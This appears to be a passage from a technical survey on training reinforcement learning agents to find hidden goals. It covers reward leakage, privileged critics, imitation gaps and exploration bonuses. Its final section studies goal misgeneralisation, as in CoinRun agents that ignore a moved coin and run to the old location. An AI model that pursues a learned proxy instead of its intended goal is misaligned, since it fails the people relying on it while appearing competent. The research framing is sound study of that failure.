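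An agent can pass the test even if the goal's location is leaking to it. One that follows the distance reward but wastes two steps per episode averages 6, which is worse than the best blind search, and it may still fail completely once that reward is removed. A suspiciously good score also doesn't show how the location reaches the policy, since it could come through the observation rather than the reward. Altering the observed reward while keeping everything else the same can distinguish the two.

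### One reward for the input, another for the update

The remedy is to stop using the same number for two purposes. A learning algorithm needs a reward to decide how to change the policy, and the policy may need a reward to work out which task it is in. These can be different rewards:

1. Decide what reward signal the agent will have at deployment, if any. In the corridor this could be 0 before arrival and 1 on arrival.
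2. Have the simulator compute both this reward, r, and the helpful training reward, r̃, and store them separately for every step.
3. Give the policy r and never r̃. The same applies to anything whose output reaches the policy, such as a recurrent memory or a network that summarises past experience.
4. Use r̃ only in calculations that update the networks, such as the returns that training tries to increase.
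5. Compare the training score with the best blind score again.

Step 3 is easy to get wrong in code. A program that stores a single reward value per step and uses it everywhere will restore the leak as soon as someone adds a shaping term to that value.

In the corridor, the policy now observes 0 after its first step whichever end the goal is at, so it must continue the same way in both cases and can do no better than 5 steps. The learning algorithm still receives feedback on every move, and if r̃ comes from potential-based shaping, the best blind search remains the best policy.

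Researchers in meta-reinforcement learning and computer vision developed several similar arrangements between 2018 and 2021. They usually worried mainly that sparse rewards are hard to learn from, and treated the leak as a complication if they mentioned it at all.

### Training on distance and testing without it

Gupta, Mendonca and colleagues (2018), in *Meta-Reinforcement Learning of Structured Exploration Strategies*, trained agents with a reward of minus the distance to the goal and tested them with a reward given only on success. Their method, MAESN, draws a random vector z at the start of each episode and keeps it fixed until the end. The policy receives the state and z, but not the reward. Because z stays fixed, each draw produces one consistent behaviour, such as walking to a particular place. The reward is used between episodes, when a gradient update shifts the distribution of z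 towards values that earned more reward.

An agent like this can't follow the distance reward from step to step the way the leaky corridor agent can. However, the updates between episodes use the distance during training and must work with the sparse reward at test time. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge this mismatch and report that the learned exploration carried over anyway.

The experiments used three families of tasks, with 100 training tasks in each. A wheeled robot and a four-legged robot had to find a goal missing from their observations, and a robotic hand had to push the correct one of several blocks to a visible target without being told which block it was. On new tasks with sparse rewards, MAESN learned faster than agents trained from scratch and ended with higher rewards, although the best agent trained from scratch nearly caught up on block pushing. MAESN also did better than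 RL², which was trained on the same distance rewards and then tested without them.

We would expect this if RL² had learned to read the distance from its reward input. Gupta and colleagues instead attribute it to RL² varying its behaviour only by adding randomness to single actions, which rarely produces purposeful movement towards any one place. Their experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations, because MAESN differs from RL² in both respects.

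There is also evidence that the mismatch can be harmless. In *Hindsight Task Relabelling*, Packer, Abbeel and Gonzalez (2021) describe their benchmark agent as never having trained on the sparse reward. The agent was based on PEARL, a method that infers a summary of the task from past experience, including rewards. It still adapted well to new goals when tested with sparse rewards only. Like MAESN, PEARL can commit to one guess about the task for a whole episode, which probably makes it less dependent on the reward at each step. The leak is probably worst for agents that revise their plans after every move.

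### MELD and its two reward streams

MELD is an agent of that kind. At every step, it uses camera images and rewards to update a belief about the state and the task, and its policy acts on that belief. In one simulated test, a robot arm had to press the correct button on a panel, and both the correct button and the panel's position changed between tasks. Zhao and colleagues note that an agent that receives a distance reward identifies the task almost immediately and moves directly to the correct button.

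They therefore trained in two stages. The first agent received the distance reward as an input and learned the direct route. They added its experience to the data of a second agent, whose belief model received only the sparse reward. They also used the distance reward to train the second agent's critic, the network that estimates how good an action is and that the algorithm uses to improve the policy. The belief model had to predict the distance reward too, and to predict it well, the belief must contain whatever the agent has found out about the goal's location. The robot needs neither the critic nor these predictions to choose its actions at test time.

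The second agent tried one button after another until it pressed the correct one, rather than copying the direct routes in its data. In the next episode, it returned to that button immediately. Its distance predictions were poor and uncertain until the first success and accurate afterwards, as expected if no information about the goal is leaking in.

Zhao and colleagues then used the same procedure on a real robot arm that had to plug an Ethernet cable into the correct port of a router. After 8 hours of training on 20 tasks, it succeeded in 90% of trials on 10 new ones. The training tasks varied fairly little, with the router moving within a 2 cm range and turning within 16 degrees. On the real arm, they compared MELD only with random actions and with an agent that does not infer the task. The experiment therefore shows that an agent trained with two reward streams can work, but not how much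 separating them contributed to its success.

In the paper's other simulated tasks, the agent received a dense reward at test time too, based on its distance from the goal or from a target speed. Success on a new goal under such conditions shows that the agent can interpret the reward, but it is little evidence that the agent can search.

### Paying for information about the goal

A developer can compute a training reward from hidden information without rewarding the agent for getting closer to the goal. Ramakrishnan and Grauman (2018), in *Sidekick Policy Learning for Active Visual Exploration*, rewarded informative views instead. Their agent starts with one narrow view of a scene or an object, chooses three camera movements, and has to reconstruct the whole from the four views. The agent is missing the rest of the scene or object rather than the location of a goal, but the training problem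 is much the same.

During training, a helper called a sidekick can see the full scene. It scores each view by how well a network can reconstruct the whole scene from that view alone, then selects the best views, skipping close neighbours. The agent earns extra reward for visiting the selected views. The agent's inputs are the images and its own camera movements, so the extra reward can affect the policy only through training updates.

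The table shows how much each form of training reduced the average reconstruction error, compared with an agent that had only one view. SUN360 contains panoramic scenes, and ModelNet Hard contains 3D objects.

| Training | SUN360 | ModelNet Hard |
|---|---|---|
| No sidekick | 34.9% | 34.6% |
| Extra rewards placed at random | 33.3% | 26.9% |
| Extra rewards from the sidekick | 38.8% | 39.8% |

The control with random rewards shows that the gain came from where the sidekick placed the rewards, not from having more of them. The sidekick's rewards are not potential-based, so they could favour a worse sequence of views. But Ramakrishnan and Grauman judged the agents by their final reconstructions, and on that measure the rewards helped more than any bias hurt.

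Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *MetaCURE*, derived a reward for information directly. Let κ be the identity of the current task, such as where the goal is, and c the agent's history so far. After action a in state s, leading to reward r and next state s′, the exploration policy earns

log p(r, s′ | κ, s, a) − log p(r, s′ | c, a)

Two networks predict what will happen next, one with access to the task's identity and the other with only the history. The bonus is high when the first network predicts well and the second predicts badly, which means the agent has just observed something that depends on the hidden part of the task. Noise that neither network can predict produces almost no bonus. In the noisy region of a test environment, the first network's average error was 1.312, while the average bonus was −0.006.

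In the corridor with a fair coin, this bonus is 0 until the agent reaches an end. The agent then receives log 2, or one bit, whether or not the goal is there, because both outcomes were equally likely given the history. Crossing to the other end adds nothing, since the agent already knows whether the goal is there. This calculation assumes that r is the deployment reward. If r were the change in distance to the goal, the first step would reveal which end has the goal. The agent would receive the whole bit on that step and learn to get information from the reward instead of by searching the corridor.

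The exploration policy never receives κ and acts on a belief inferred from its history. Zhang and colleagues train it on an information bonus plus a weighted share of the sparse task reward. A second policy, trained on the task reward alone, acts in the final episode. The method uses no distance reward. They tested MetaCURE on six sets of simulated control tasks and two sets of robot-arm tasks, and on most of them it clearly outperformed PEARL, RL² and other methods under the same sparse rewards. Removing the information bonus greatly reduced performance.

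Those scores count only the last episode, after one to three episodes of unpenalized exploration. If the evaluation reward penalizes every step of the search, as it does in the corridor, the number of steps the agent takes to gather information also matters, and this objective doesn't measure it.

### Relabelling failed searches

Packer and colleagues removed the need for a distance reward by changing which goal an attempt is scored against. When an agent searches for a hidden goal and ends up somewhere else, the program picks a place the agent did reach, treats it as the goal, and recalculates the sparse reward for the stored steps. This turns the failed search into a successful search for a different goal. The input uses the sparse reward in both training and testing, so the agent has no dense signal to depend on.

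The relabelling must be consistent within a batch of data, because the agent has to infer one task from all of it. Packer and colleagues therefore assign the same new goal to the steps from a single episode. They tested this on a point robot, a wheeled robot and a four-legged robot, with 100 training goals and 100 test goals for each. Agents trained with relabelling performed about as well as the benchmark trained on distance. PEARL trained on the sparse reward without relabelling failed to learn a reasonable strategy in the same amount of training.

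Relabelling can also teach the agent the wrong search order, a problem Packer and colleagues discuss. The best order depends on how likely the goal is to be in each place, and relabelling skews the training data towards places the agent already tends to reach. Suppose the corridor's goal is at the near end in 30% of episodes. Searching the far end first then takes 5.8 steps on average, against 6.2 for searching the near end first. If the program relabels a tenth of the training data, and all of the new goals are at the near end, the near end's share rises to 0.9 × 30% + 10% = 37%. On that mixture, searching the near end first looks better, at 5.78 steps against 6.22.

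The same shift appeared in the point-robot experiments. When relabelling was frequent, the new goals ended up an average of 0.5 from the start, while the real ones were 2.0 away. Low relabelling probabilities of 0.1 to 0.3 kept the new goals' distances closer to the real ones and often worked best. Packer and colleagues suggest two further safeguards, though their own experiments did not need them. One is to relabel only tasks in which the agent has never earned a reward, and the other is to reduce the relabelling probability to zero as training goes on.

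The table compares what the agent can respond to under each method with what drives its learning.

| Method | Reward the agent can respond to in training | Reward behind the updates | What training requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAESN (Gupta and colleagues) | Distance, but only between episodes | Distance | The goal's location |
| MELD, second stage (Zhao and colleagues) | Sparse, at every step | Distance | The goal's location and a first agent trained on distance |
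| Sidekick (Ramakrishnan and Grauman) | None | Reconstruction error and a score for each view | The full scene |
| MetaCURE (Zhang and colleagues) | Sparse | Sparse, plus an information bonus for exploring | The identity of each training task |
| Relabelling (Packer and colleagues) | Sparse, for real or substituted goals | The same | A way to tell which goal an attempt would have achieved |

When the goal is simply a place, a simulator can usually meet any of these requirements. Relabelling becomes difficult when success takes several stages, as in Packer and colleagues' example of retrieving an object from a drawer, because an untrained robot's failures may not count as success at any useful task. A developer who can measure progress through the stages would do better to keep that measure as a training reward and withhold it from the policy's input, as in MELD.

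## Hiding the goal from the policy while still using it in training

Separate reward streams keep the goal's location from reaching the policy through the reward, but it can still reach the policy through the observation. The simplest way to prevent this is to leave the goal out of the observation in every training episode and give the policy a memory. A policy trained this way cannot depend on seeing the goal, because it never saw it in training. But it also gets no help from the developer's knowledge of where the goal is, and whether it can manage without that help depends heavily on the task.

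### Hiding the goal throughout

*Investigating Navigation Strategies in the Morris Water Maze through Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes a case where the plain method worked. In the original water maze, used in animal research, a mouse swims in a pool of opaque water until it finds a hidden platform. The simulated version is a square box 300 units wide, with an invisible platform 20 units wide in the south-east corner. The agent starts at a random place, facing a random direction. It sees the colour and distance of the walls along 12 lines in a narrow field of view. Reaching the platform gives a reward of 1, every other step gives 0, and an episode lasts at most 200 steps.

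The agents used a small recurrent network and trained for 3 million steps. In most of the experiments, their only landmark was a small poster on the north wall. The researchers used an image classifier to sort the agents' paths into five strategies: getting stuck, circling, testing corners, heading for the platform indirectly, and heading straight for it. The classifier was about 80% accurate, so the share of each strategy is approximate. Early in training, the agents mostly used strategies that ignored location. Testing corners and heading for the platform became more common later, a trend also seen in rodents and people.

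However, the agent did not have to rediscover the platform's corner in each episode. The network could store that corner in its weights during training, leaving the agent to work out its own position, as in the four-cell corridor of Kaelbling and colleagues. Success on this task is good evidence that an agent with memory can work out its own hidden position, but weak evidence that it can find a goal that might be anywhere.

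The study also tried auxiliary tasks, which require the network to produce extra outputs or reward it for extra behaviour during training. Tasks that encouraged exploration sped up early learning. Tasks that required the network to predict a category made the agents use location more often and more consistently. For a hidden goal, a natural auxiliary task is to predict where the goal is, much as MELD's belief model had to predict the distance reward. The simulator provides the goal's true location only as a training target, so the policy doesn't need it at deployment.

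*ColorGrid* (Risukhin, Rao and colleagues, 2025) studies a task where standard training failed. Two agents, a leader and a follower, move around a 32 × 32 grid in which a tenth of the cells hold a block in one of three colours. Collecting a block of the goal colour gives both agents a reward, and collecting any other block gives both a penalty of 1. The goal colour changes with a probability of about 2% at each step. Only the leader knows the current goal colour, so the follower has to infer it from what the leader collects.

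The follower had a recurrent memory and learned alongside a leader that was already competent and had stopped learning. Both had trained with a multi-agent version of PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm. What the follower learned depended on the average value of a random block:

- With +4 for the goal colour, a random block was worth picking up, and the follower collected every block in its path.
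- With +1, a random block lost reward on average, and the follower collected nothing.
- With +2, a random block was worth 0 on average, and the follower often picked the right colour but still made mistakes.

A hand-written rule that sent the follower to blocks of the colour the leader had last collected scored well above all three. So the leader's behaviour contained the information, and training failed to make proper use of it. Risukhin and colleagues ran each of these training conditions only once, but the gap was large. The reward varied little when they set the probability of a goal change anywhere from 0 to 75%, so the changing goal was not the only difficulty.

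A likely reason is that the follower has to learn to gather information while also learning to use it, a difficulty that Poddar and colleagues describe for searching. Neither watching the leader nor acting on a colour helps the follower until it does both. Two results suggest that showing the goal during training can help. Followers that started from networks trained with the colour in view did better than those that started from scratch. Predicting the colour as an auxiliary task also raised the score from 32.8 to 48.8, although both agents knew the colour in that test.

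### Showing the goal some of the time

A developer can show the goal in some episodes and hide it in others, but the effect depends on whether the goal stays hidden for the whole episode. Suppose the corridor's goal is visible at each step with probability one half. A policy with memory needs to see it only once. If the policy starts by moving left and heads for the goal once it sees it, it averages 3.75 steps. It reaches an empty end in one episode in eight, compared with one in four if the developer hides the goal throughout half the episodes.

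The difference is much larger in longer searches. If every distance is ten times longer, the agent gets 20 chances to see the goal before it reaches the near end, so it gets there without seeing the goal only about once in a million tries. It would get almost no practice at continuing after a failed search. Hiding the goal for whole episodes avoids this, and the policy can learn to search in those episodes and walk straight to the goal in the others.

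Kamienny, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2020), in *Privileged Information Dropout in Reinforcement Learning*, used a subtler kind of masking. Their policy computes features h(x) from its ordinary observation x. A second network receives the privileged view x* and sets the amount of random noise by which training multiplies those features:

z = h(x) · LogNormal(0, h*(x*))

The training objective includes a term, β log h*(x*), that favours more noise, so a feature stays clean only where noise would hurt performance. In effect, the privileged view determines which parts of the ordinary observation the policy relies on. At deployment, the developer discards the second network and sets the noise to zero.

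The test environment was a row of three 6 × 6 rooms. The agent started in the left or centre room, saw only the 5 × 5 cells around it, and had 100 steps to reach a goal. Each action reduced the reward by 0.1, and reaching the goal added 10. The privileged view was either the whole environment or the current room with the correct exit coloured in. All agents trained for 10,000 episodes, with five runs per method.

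Only the agent with privileged dropout and an agent that could see everything, even at test time, solved the task consistently from every starting position. The others often failed when they started in the left room, which was farthest from the goal. These included a plain recurrent agent, an agent with the auxiliary task of reconstructing the full view, and a student that copied a fully informed teacher. Noise that did not depend on the privileged view did not help, and noise that increased on a fixed schedule gave poor results.

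Why the method worked is less clear. Kamienny and colleagues tested how accurately a simple classifier could predict the agent's position from its memory. The accuracy was 88.8% with privileged dropout, slightly below the 90.1% for the plain agent and well below the 94.8% for the agent with the reconstruction task. The classifier always identified the right room when the privileged network was on, but not when it was off. This suggests that the noise carries some location information during training, so the method does not rule out a leak. The policy evidently worked without that information in these rooms, but the task there was to find a route to a goal beyond the agent's starting area, with little need to check several possible places.

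### Charging for goal information

Another approach leaves the goal in the policy's input but penalises the policy for using it. Goyal, Islam and colleagues (2019), in *InfoBot*, trained agents to maximise

J = E[r] − β I(A; G | S)

Here r is the reward and I(A; G | S) is the mutual information between the action A and the goal G given the agent's situation S, which measures how much knowing the goal helps to predict the action. The weight β sets the price. The same penalty can be written as

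I(A; G | S) = E[ D_KL( π(A | S, G) ‖ π₀(A | S) ) ]

where D_KL measures the difference between two probability distributions, and π₀ is a default policy that averages the agent's behaviour over all goals:

π₀(A | S) = Σ_g p(g) π(A | S, g)

Training penalizes the agent whenever the goal makes it act differently from how it usually would. In practice, an encoder compresses the goal into a randomly sampled code, and the penalty applies to the information this code carries about the goal, which is at least as much as the actions use.

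In the corridor, one bit is enough to choose the correct end. An agent that uses the goal once, at cell 0, and then keeps walking takes 3 steps on average and receives the penalty β once. If β is 1 step per bit, its total is 4, which is better than the 5 for a blind search. If β is 3, its total is 6, and the blind search is better. The penalty moves the agent towards searching only when β is high enough, and the developer has to find that value by trial.

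The main test of transfer used mazes with dead ends. The agent saw only a small window of the maze and received a reward of 1 at the goal. Agents trained on 6 × 6 mazes and were then tested on 11 × 11 mazes. The table gives the share of the larger mazes in which they reached the goal, averaged over three runs.

| Agent | Success on 11 × 11 mazes |
|---|---|
| Actor-critic | 5% |
| PPO | 8% |
| Actor-critic with a bonus for rarely visited places | 7% |
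| Curiosity bonus for surprising observations | 47% |
| Goal as an input, shown as a top-down image | 7% |
| Goal as an input, given as relative distance | 15% |
| Feudal RL, in which one part of the agent sets subgoals for another | 37% |
| InfoBot | 64% |

Agents that received the goal with no penalty for using it did badly, so access to the goal does not explain InfoBot's success. When agents had to find an object among nine rooms, removing only the penalty reduced success from 81% to 44% in slightly larger rooms and from 61% to 24% in much larger ones. With the penalty, agents developed habits that worked for many goals, such as following walls or going from doorway to doorway through the middle of each room.

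These are search habits, but InfoBot agents still receive the goal at test time. The results show that using the goal less can help a policy transfer to larger mazes, but not what happens when the goal is withheld. In that case, a developer could use the default policy π₀, though Goyal and colleagues never had the agent follow it. In the corridor, an agent that looks at the goal once would by default pick an end at random, and it has had no practice turning back if the goal isn't there.

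The penalty has a second use that fits hidden goals better. It is large at junctions, where the goal determines which way to turn, and small in hallways. After training the first agent, the researchers froze its encoder and gave a new agent a bonus for visiting places where the penalty was large, reducing the bonus after repeated visits. With five rooms, the new agent succeeded 85% of the time, against 54% for the curiosity bonus and 0% for a bonus based on visits alone. With three rooms, it did slightly worse than both, at 90% against 95%. The new agent also had the goal as an input, but the idea of rewarding an agent for reaching junctions would carry over to an agent without it.

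An InfoBot agent reads the goal at every step, even when it barely uses it. *The Variational Bandwidth Bottleneck* (Goyal, Bengio and colleagues, 2020) instead has the agent decide whether to read the goal before seeing anything about it. A network takes the ordinary observation and outputs a probability. The agent receives the goal with that probability and random noise otherwise. The objective again penalizes goal information, so the agent learns to read the goal where it is most useful.

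Agents were trained in mazes with two small rooms, then moved to mazes with more and larger rooms. The goal information was the relative distance to the goal.

| Agent | Six rooms | Twelve rooms |
|---|---|---|
| Always reads the goal, no penalty | 66% | 49% |
| InfoBot | 72% | 55% |
| Reads the goal at random times | 60% | 41% |
| Looking is an action with a small cost | 57% | 43% |
| Bandwidth bottleneck | 82% | 60% |

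About 76% of the agent's looks came near junctions, compared with 60% for InfoBot. The agent also beat InfoBot in the object search, 64% to 46% in the smaller test and 52% to 22% in the larger one. But InfoBot's own paper reports 81% and 61% on tests with the same names. The gap between the two sets of InfoBot results is larger than the claimed advantage, so it is unclear which method is better.

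Training the agent with a reward penalty for looking up the goal's location is right if the deployed agent can also look at a similar penalty, for instance by asking a person or switching on an expensive sensor. In the corridor, looking before setting out is worth up to two steps, and an agent trained with the true penalty could learn this. If the deployed agent won't be able to look, it also needs training episodes in which looking is impossible, or it may never learn what to do without knowing where the goal is.

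### A critic that sees the goal

In an actor-critic algorithm such as MELD's, the critic's estimates serve only to update the policy, or actor, so the developer can give the goal's location to the critic and withhold it from the actor. The actor's update is an average of terms of the form

∇ log π(a | h) · Q(h, s, a)

where h is the history, s is the full state, and Q is the critic's estimate for action a. The update raises the probability of actions with high estimates. As with shaping, an actor that sees only h can respond only to the average over the places where the goal might be.

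Suppose the corridor agent goes to one end and then, if necessary, to the other. For a first step to the left, the critic should estimate −2 if the goal is at the near end and −8 if it is at the far end, an average of −5. For a first step to the right, the estimates should be −10 and −4, an average of −7. Each update favours the end where the goal is, but the actor learns to search the near end first because the two first steps differ by 8 when the goal is there and by only 4 when it is at the far end. Removing the critic at deployment doesn't affect the actor, because the critic was never part of its input.

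This requires giving the critic the history as well as the state. Under the best blind search, an agent at cell −1 whose goal is at the far end has 7 steps left if it is heading to the near end, but only 5 if it is on its way back. A critic given only the agent's and goal's locations cannot distinguish these cases and would learn to predict the average, 6, for both. Cai and colleagues point out this bias in critics conditioned only on the state, and they condition theirs on the history too.

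It also matters which agent's future the critic estimates. In *PIGDreamer*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025) define the value of a state in their theory by assuming that the agent will see the state from then on and act perfectly. They prove that the average of these values is never lower than the true value for an agent that cannot see the state, and conclude that privileged information produces better policies. In the corridor, the two values are −3 and −5, but no blind policy can reach −3. This value also cannot guide the search there, because every step in either direction from any interior cell scores −4, which gives the agent no reason to head for an end.

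PIGDreamer's practical results are more encouraging than this theorem. The method trains its actor in a learned model of the environment. The actor uses only ordinary observations, while the critics and the networks that predict rewards and costs also use privileged information. On simulated tasks with safety limits, Huang and colleagues report a 136% improvement in performance with 28% more training time. They also trained the ordinary representation to resemble a privileged one, so the improvement is hard to attribute to the critics alone.

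Cai and colleagues provide a guarantee that does concern the deployed policy. They first show that the usual privileged actor-critic method can need an impractical number of episodes, because it updates the policy only for the histories it has visited, and the number of possible histories grows exponentially with their length. Their own version updates every short history at once:

π_new(a | h) ∝ π_old(a | h) · exp( η Σ_s b(s | h) Q(h, s, a) )

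Here b(s | h) is the belief, and η controls the size of the update. The sum is the same average that gave −5 and −7 in the corridor. With this method, the number of episodes needed to learn a nearly optimal policy grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, although the computing time grows somewhat faster.

The full guarantee requires each observation to carry some information about the state. If two beliefs about the state differ by some amount, the probabilities of the resulting observations must differ by at least a fixed positive fraction of that amount. The seven-cell corridor violates this condition because the agent at cell 0 observes the same thing wherever the goal is, which makes the fraction 0. If the developer can supply an accurate belief, there is still a weaker guarantee that the method finds nearly the best policy among those with a fixed length of memory. When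 the agent can detect the goal only on arrival, the belief is often easy to compute, but the memory must be long enough to record where the agent has looked, and computing time grows quickly with memory length.

### Copying a teacher that sees the goal

A quicker way to use the goal's location is to train a teacher that sees it and then train a student to copy the teacher's actions without seeing it. The teacher's problem is easy, and the student gets an action to imitate at every step, but that action is correct only for an agent that knows where the goal is.

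If the student minimises the usual imitation loss, its best policy is the average of the teacher's actions over the possible goals:

π_student(a | h) = Σ_g Pr(g | h) π_teacher(a | x, g)

where x is the agent's own situation. Weihs and colleagues (2021) called the resulting loss of performance the imitation gap. The three-door example of Poddar and colleagues is one case of it.

In the corridor, the student's first step is therefore left or right with equal probability. If it steps left, it keeps going left, because in the teacher's data a step left is always followed by another. Half the time it reaches an empty end, and the teacher's data has no example of turning back from there.

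A common remedy for unfamiliar situations is to let the student act during training and record what the teacher would do wherever the student ends up. This teaches the student to turn back, because the teacher points right when the near end is empty. But at every cell before the student reaches an end, the teacher points left for one goal and right for the other, so the student learns to move in either direction with equal probability. It takes 8 steps on average to reach an end, and half the time it must then cross six more cells, for an average of 11 steps. That is better than the 26 steps of an agent that always moves at random, but more than twice the 5 steps of the best search.

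More data would not close the gap. Cai and colleagues construct a one-step problem with two states, two actions and two observations in which the copied policy falls short of the best blind policy by at least

(1 − ε)(1 − ω) / 4

on a scale where the largest reward is 1. Here ω is the fraction that measures how informative the observations are, and ε can be as small as one likes. The bound holds even with unlimited data, whatever policy collects it, and for a broad family of ways to measure the difference between student and teacher.

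Copying the teacher does work when the history always determines the state. The student can then learn to work out the state from its previous estimate, its last action and the new observation, and take the action the teacher would take there. If the chance of any mistake in an episode of H steps is at most ε, and no step's reward exceeds 1, the student's return is at most Hε below the teacher's. The number of episodes and the computing time both stay polynomial. Without privileged information, some of these problems require a number of episodes that grows exponentially with the length of history needed to identify the state.

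Copying had the highest average reward in each of the eight settings of this kind tested, all with only two or three states, but it often beat the researchers' own privileged actor-critic method by only a small margin. In one setting, the rewards were 6.44 for copying, 6.01 for their method and 5.33 for the usual privileged actor-critic.

The condition has to hold from the first observation, and a hidden goal prevents this. The corridor's moves are perfectly predictable, but its goal is placed at random, and no history determines the goal's location until the agent has reached an end. Copying therefore works well for hidden variables that ordinary behaviour reveals, such as a robot's position in a building it knows, but poorly for those the agent must act specifically to discover.

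### Adding what the teacher leaves out

One approach is to combine imitation with reward. The student can learn from the reward which end to visit first, and the teacher can still help with the parts of the task that do not depend on the hidden goal. With a fixed mixture, imitation still pushes the student to choose its first step at random, though less strongly. Weihs and colleagues instead vary the weight on imitation from one situation to another. They train an additional policy by imitation alone and check how closely it matches the teacher. The student mainly imitates where the match is close and mainly learns from reward elsewhere.

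In the corridor, before the agent has reached an end, the copied policy picks a direction at random while the teacher always heads for the goal. The two match poorly, so under this rule the student learns from reward. After a failed search, the copied policy and the teacher both head for the other end, so the student learns by imitation. In a large environment, the student would still have to learn the difficult part from reward, even a sparse reward if the developer provides nothing better, but it could learn the rest by imitation.

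Another approach is to learn exploration separately. DREAM (Liu and colleagues, 2021) addresses the circular problem that appeared in ColorGrid, where information is useless to an agent that cannot act on it. During training, one policy learns to complete the current task from a compressed description of it, which leaves out details the policy does not need. A second policy explores without the description and earns a reward at each step for how much its latest observation helps predict the description. At deployment, the agent explores for one episode, infers the description from what it saw, and gives it to the first policy. Each policy can learn before the other performs well, and the exploring policy does not have to imitate an informed teacher.

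Aoyama, Moura and colleagues (2025), in *Poke and Strike*, applied a similar division to a robot arm that had to hit a puck into a target area beyond its reach. The hidden variables were the puck's friction and centre of mass, not the location of the target. The robot could not retrieve the puck after a bad shot, so it had to learn about the puck first, by poking it gently. Training had four steps:

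1. Train a task policy that receives the puck's true properties.
2. Feed that policy wrong values, one property at a time, and measure how fast its success rate falls. This gives a tolerance for each property, which is tight for those that matter.
3. Train an exploration policy together with a network that estimates the properties from the puck's motion. The policy earns its reward when every estimate is within tolerance, and a penalty if it pushes the puck out of the workspace.
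4. Work out from successful trials how certain the estimates must be before the robot should switch from exploring to striking.

The table compares the success rates in simulation, averaged over three training runs.

| Method | Success |
|---|---|
| Separate exploration policy | 90.1% |
| Reward only, with several recent observations | 35.4% |
| The same, with an added reward for estimating the properties | 34.8% |
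| Informed policy run on estimated properties | 33.7% |
| Informed policy run on a learned summary of the properties | 31.0% |
| Reward only, with the current observation | 25.4% |
| Reward only, with a recurrent memory | 23.3% |
| Student copying an informed teacher | 23.0% |

The student came last even though it trained with the teacher's advice on situations it had reached itself. The informed policy strikes immediately because it already has the information it needs, so a student that imitates it does not learn to poke the puck first. Agents trained with memory and reward but no teacher did hardly better. Some of them began to push the puck experimentally, but the reward came only after the shot, which made it hard for the algorithm to connect success with the earlier pushes.

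Performance also depended on the tolerances. Task success fell to 47.3% when Aoyama and colleagues used the loosest tolerance for every property. With the tightest tolerances, the robot completed its exploration only 8.0% of the time. On a real arm, the full method succeeded in eight of nine shots with three kinds of puck, though the researchers saw a clear mismatch with the simulation when a puck's centre of mass was off-centre.

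For a hidden goal, the corresponding exploration policy would earn its reward once the agent knew where the goal was. In the corridor, this gives the best search when the goal is equally likely to be at either end, because the agent can learn the location in two steps by visiting the near end. If the goal is at the near end only 30% of the time, visiting the near end is still the quickest way to learn the location, but the best search visits the far end first. The separately trained explorer would then average 6.2 steps rather than 5.8, because its reward counts the steps until the agent knows the location but not the walk to the goal afterwards. A developer who cares about total search time could start from the combined policy and train it further on −1 per step, with the goal still hidden, so that it can learn to visit the far end first.

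## Varying where the goal is placed during training

If the goal is usually in the same place, an agent can learn that place even when neither its observations nor its rewards reveal it, as with the fixed platform in the simulated water maze. This helps while the goal stays there. If the goal moves, the agent's performance depends on what it does after finding the usual place empty.

### Expectations and habits

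Suppose the goal of the seven-cell corridor is at +4 in every training episode. One policy walks right and, if the far end is empty, turns round and searches the near end. Another walks right and stays there. The far end is never empty during training, so both policies take 4 steps every time and their training results are identical.

The first policy encodes an expectation about where the goal is, while the second is a fixed habit. The table shows the average number of steps each policy takes when the goal is sometimes at −2, counting an episode as 20 steps if the agent never reaches the goal.

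| Share of episodes with the goal at −2 | Right, then back if empty | Right, then stay | Best blind search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4.00 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| 1% | 4.06 | 4.16 | 4.06 |
| 10% | 4.60 | 5.60 | 4.60 |
| 50% | 7.00 | 12.00 | 5.00 |

In the first three rows, the expectation is justified, and searching the far end first is the best strategy. In the last row, the expectation is out of date and adds 2 steps per episode, but the agent still finds the goal. The habit fails in half the episodes.

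The second row suggests why a few exceptions may not be enough. With the goal at −2 in 1% of episodes, the habit takes only 0.1 more steps per episode than the better policy, a difference that noise in training can easily hide. The habit is also simpler to learn, because the agent doesn't have to remember where it has looked.

### What counts as goal misgeneralisation

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) gave the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralisation in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They define it as a failure in which an agent, under conditions unlike those in training, earns a low reward because it still acts capably but appears to pursue a different goal. This can happen even when the training reward is entirely correct, so it is a different problem from rewarding the wrong behaviour.

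To make "appears to pursue a goal" precise, they compare two explanations of the agent's path τ:

p_agent(τ) = Σ_R p(τ | R) η(R)  and  p_device(τ) = Σ_d p(τ | d) η(d)

The first averages over goals R that the agent might be pursuing, and the second over fixed rules d that have no goal. The weights η are prior probabilities. A policy misgeneralises its goal if its reward is low and the first explanation fits its paths better on average. In a small grid world, this test gave a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed to a policy that reliably walked to the goal's old location, and 0.07 to one that had memorised a single route and moved randomly elsewhere. The calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments.

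Langosco and colleagues name two necessary conditions for goal misgeneralization. Training must be varied enough for the agent to acquire robust skills, and there must be a proxy, a feature that coincides with the goal during training but not later. They expect agents to prefer proxies that are simpler than the goal or that give more frequent feedback.

Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, add that a failure counts as goal misgeneralization only if the agent is capable of achieving the intended goal in the new conditions. An agent may not meet this condition when the goal is hidden. The agent that ignores a visible coin could have picked it up, but the corridor agent with the fixed habit may never have learned to turn round at an empty end, in which case its failure is partly a lack of skill. An agent that goes to the usual place first and then keeps looking has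 not failed.

### Coins and cheese

The best-known demonstration uses CoinRun, a video game in which the agent starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In training, Langosco and colleagues always put the coin at the right-hand end and rewarded the agent only for reaching it. When they then put the coin in random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level. Every level had a new layout, so the agent must have learned to handle new obstacles rather than memorised a few routes, but it had not learned to look for the coin.

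Some agents trained with the coin in a random place in a share of the levels. Failures became less common as this share rose, and 2% was enough to reduce them greatly.

Some agents that ignore the coin will run into it anyway. Langosco and colleagues therefore calculated how often an agent would collect an invisible coin, and found that even agents trained with the coin in a fixed place collected it slightly more often than that. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different learning algorithm and a network with memory. Their agent earned almost the same reward whether or not the coin was visible, so it was probably collecting coins only by accident.

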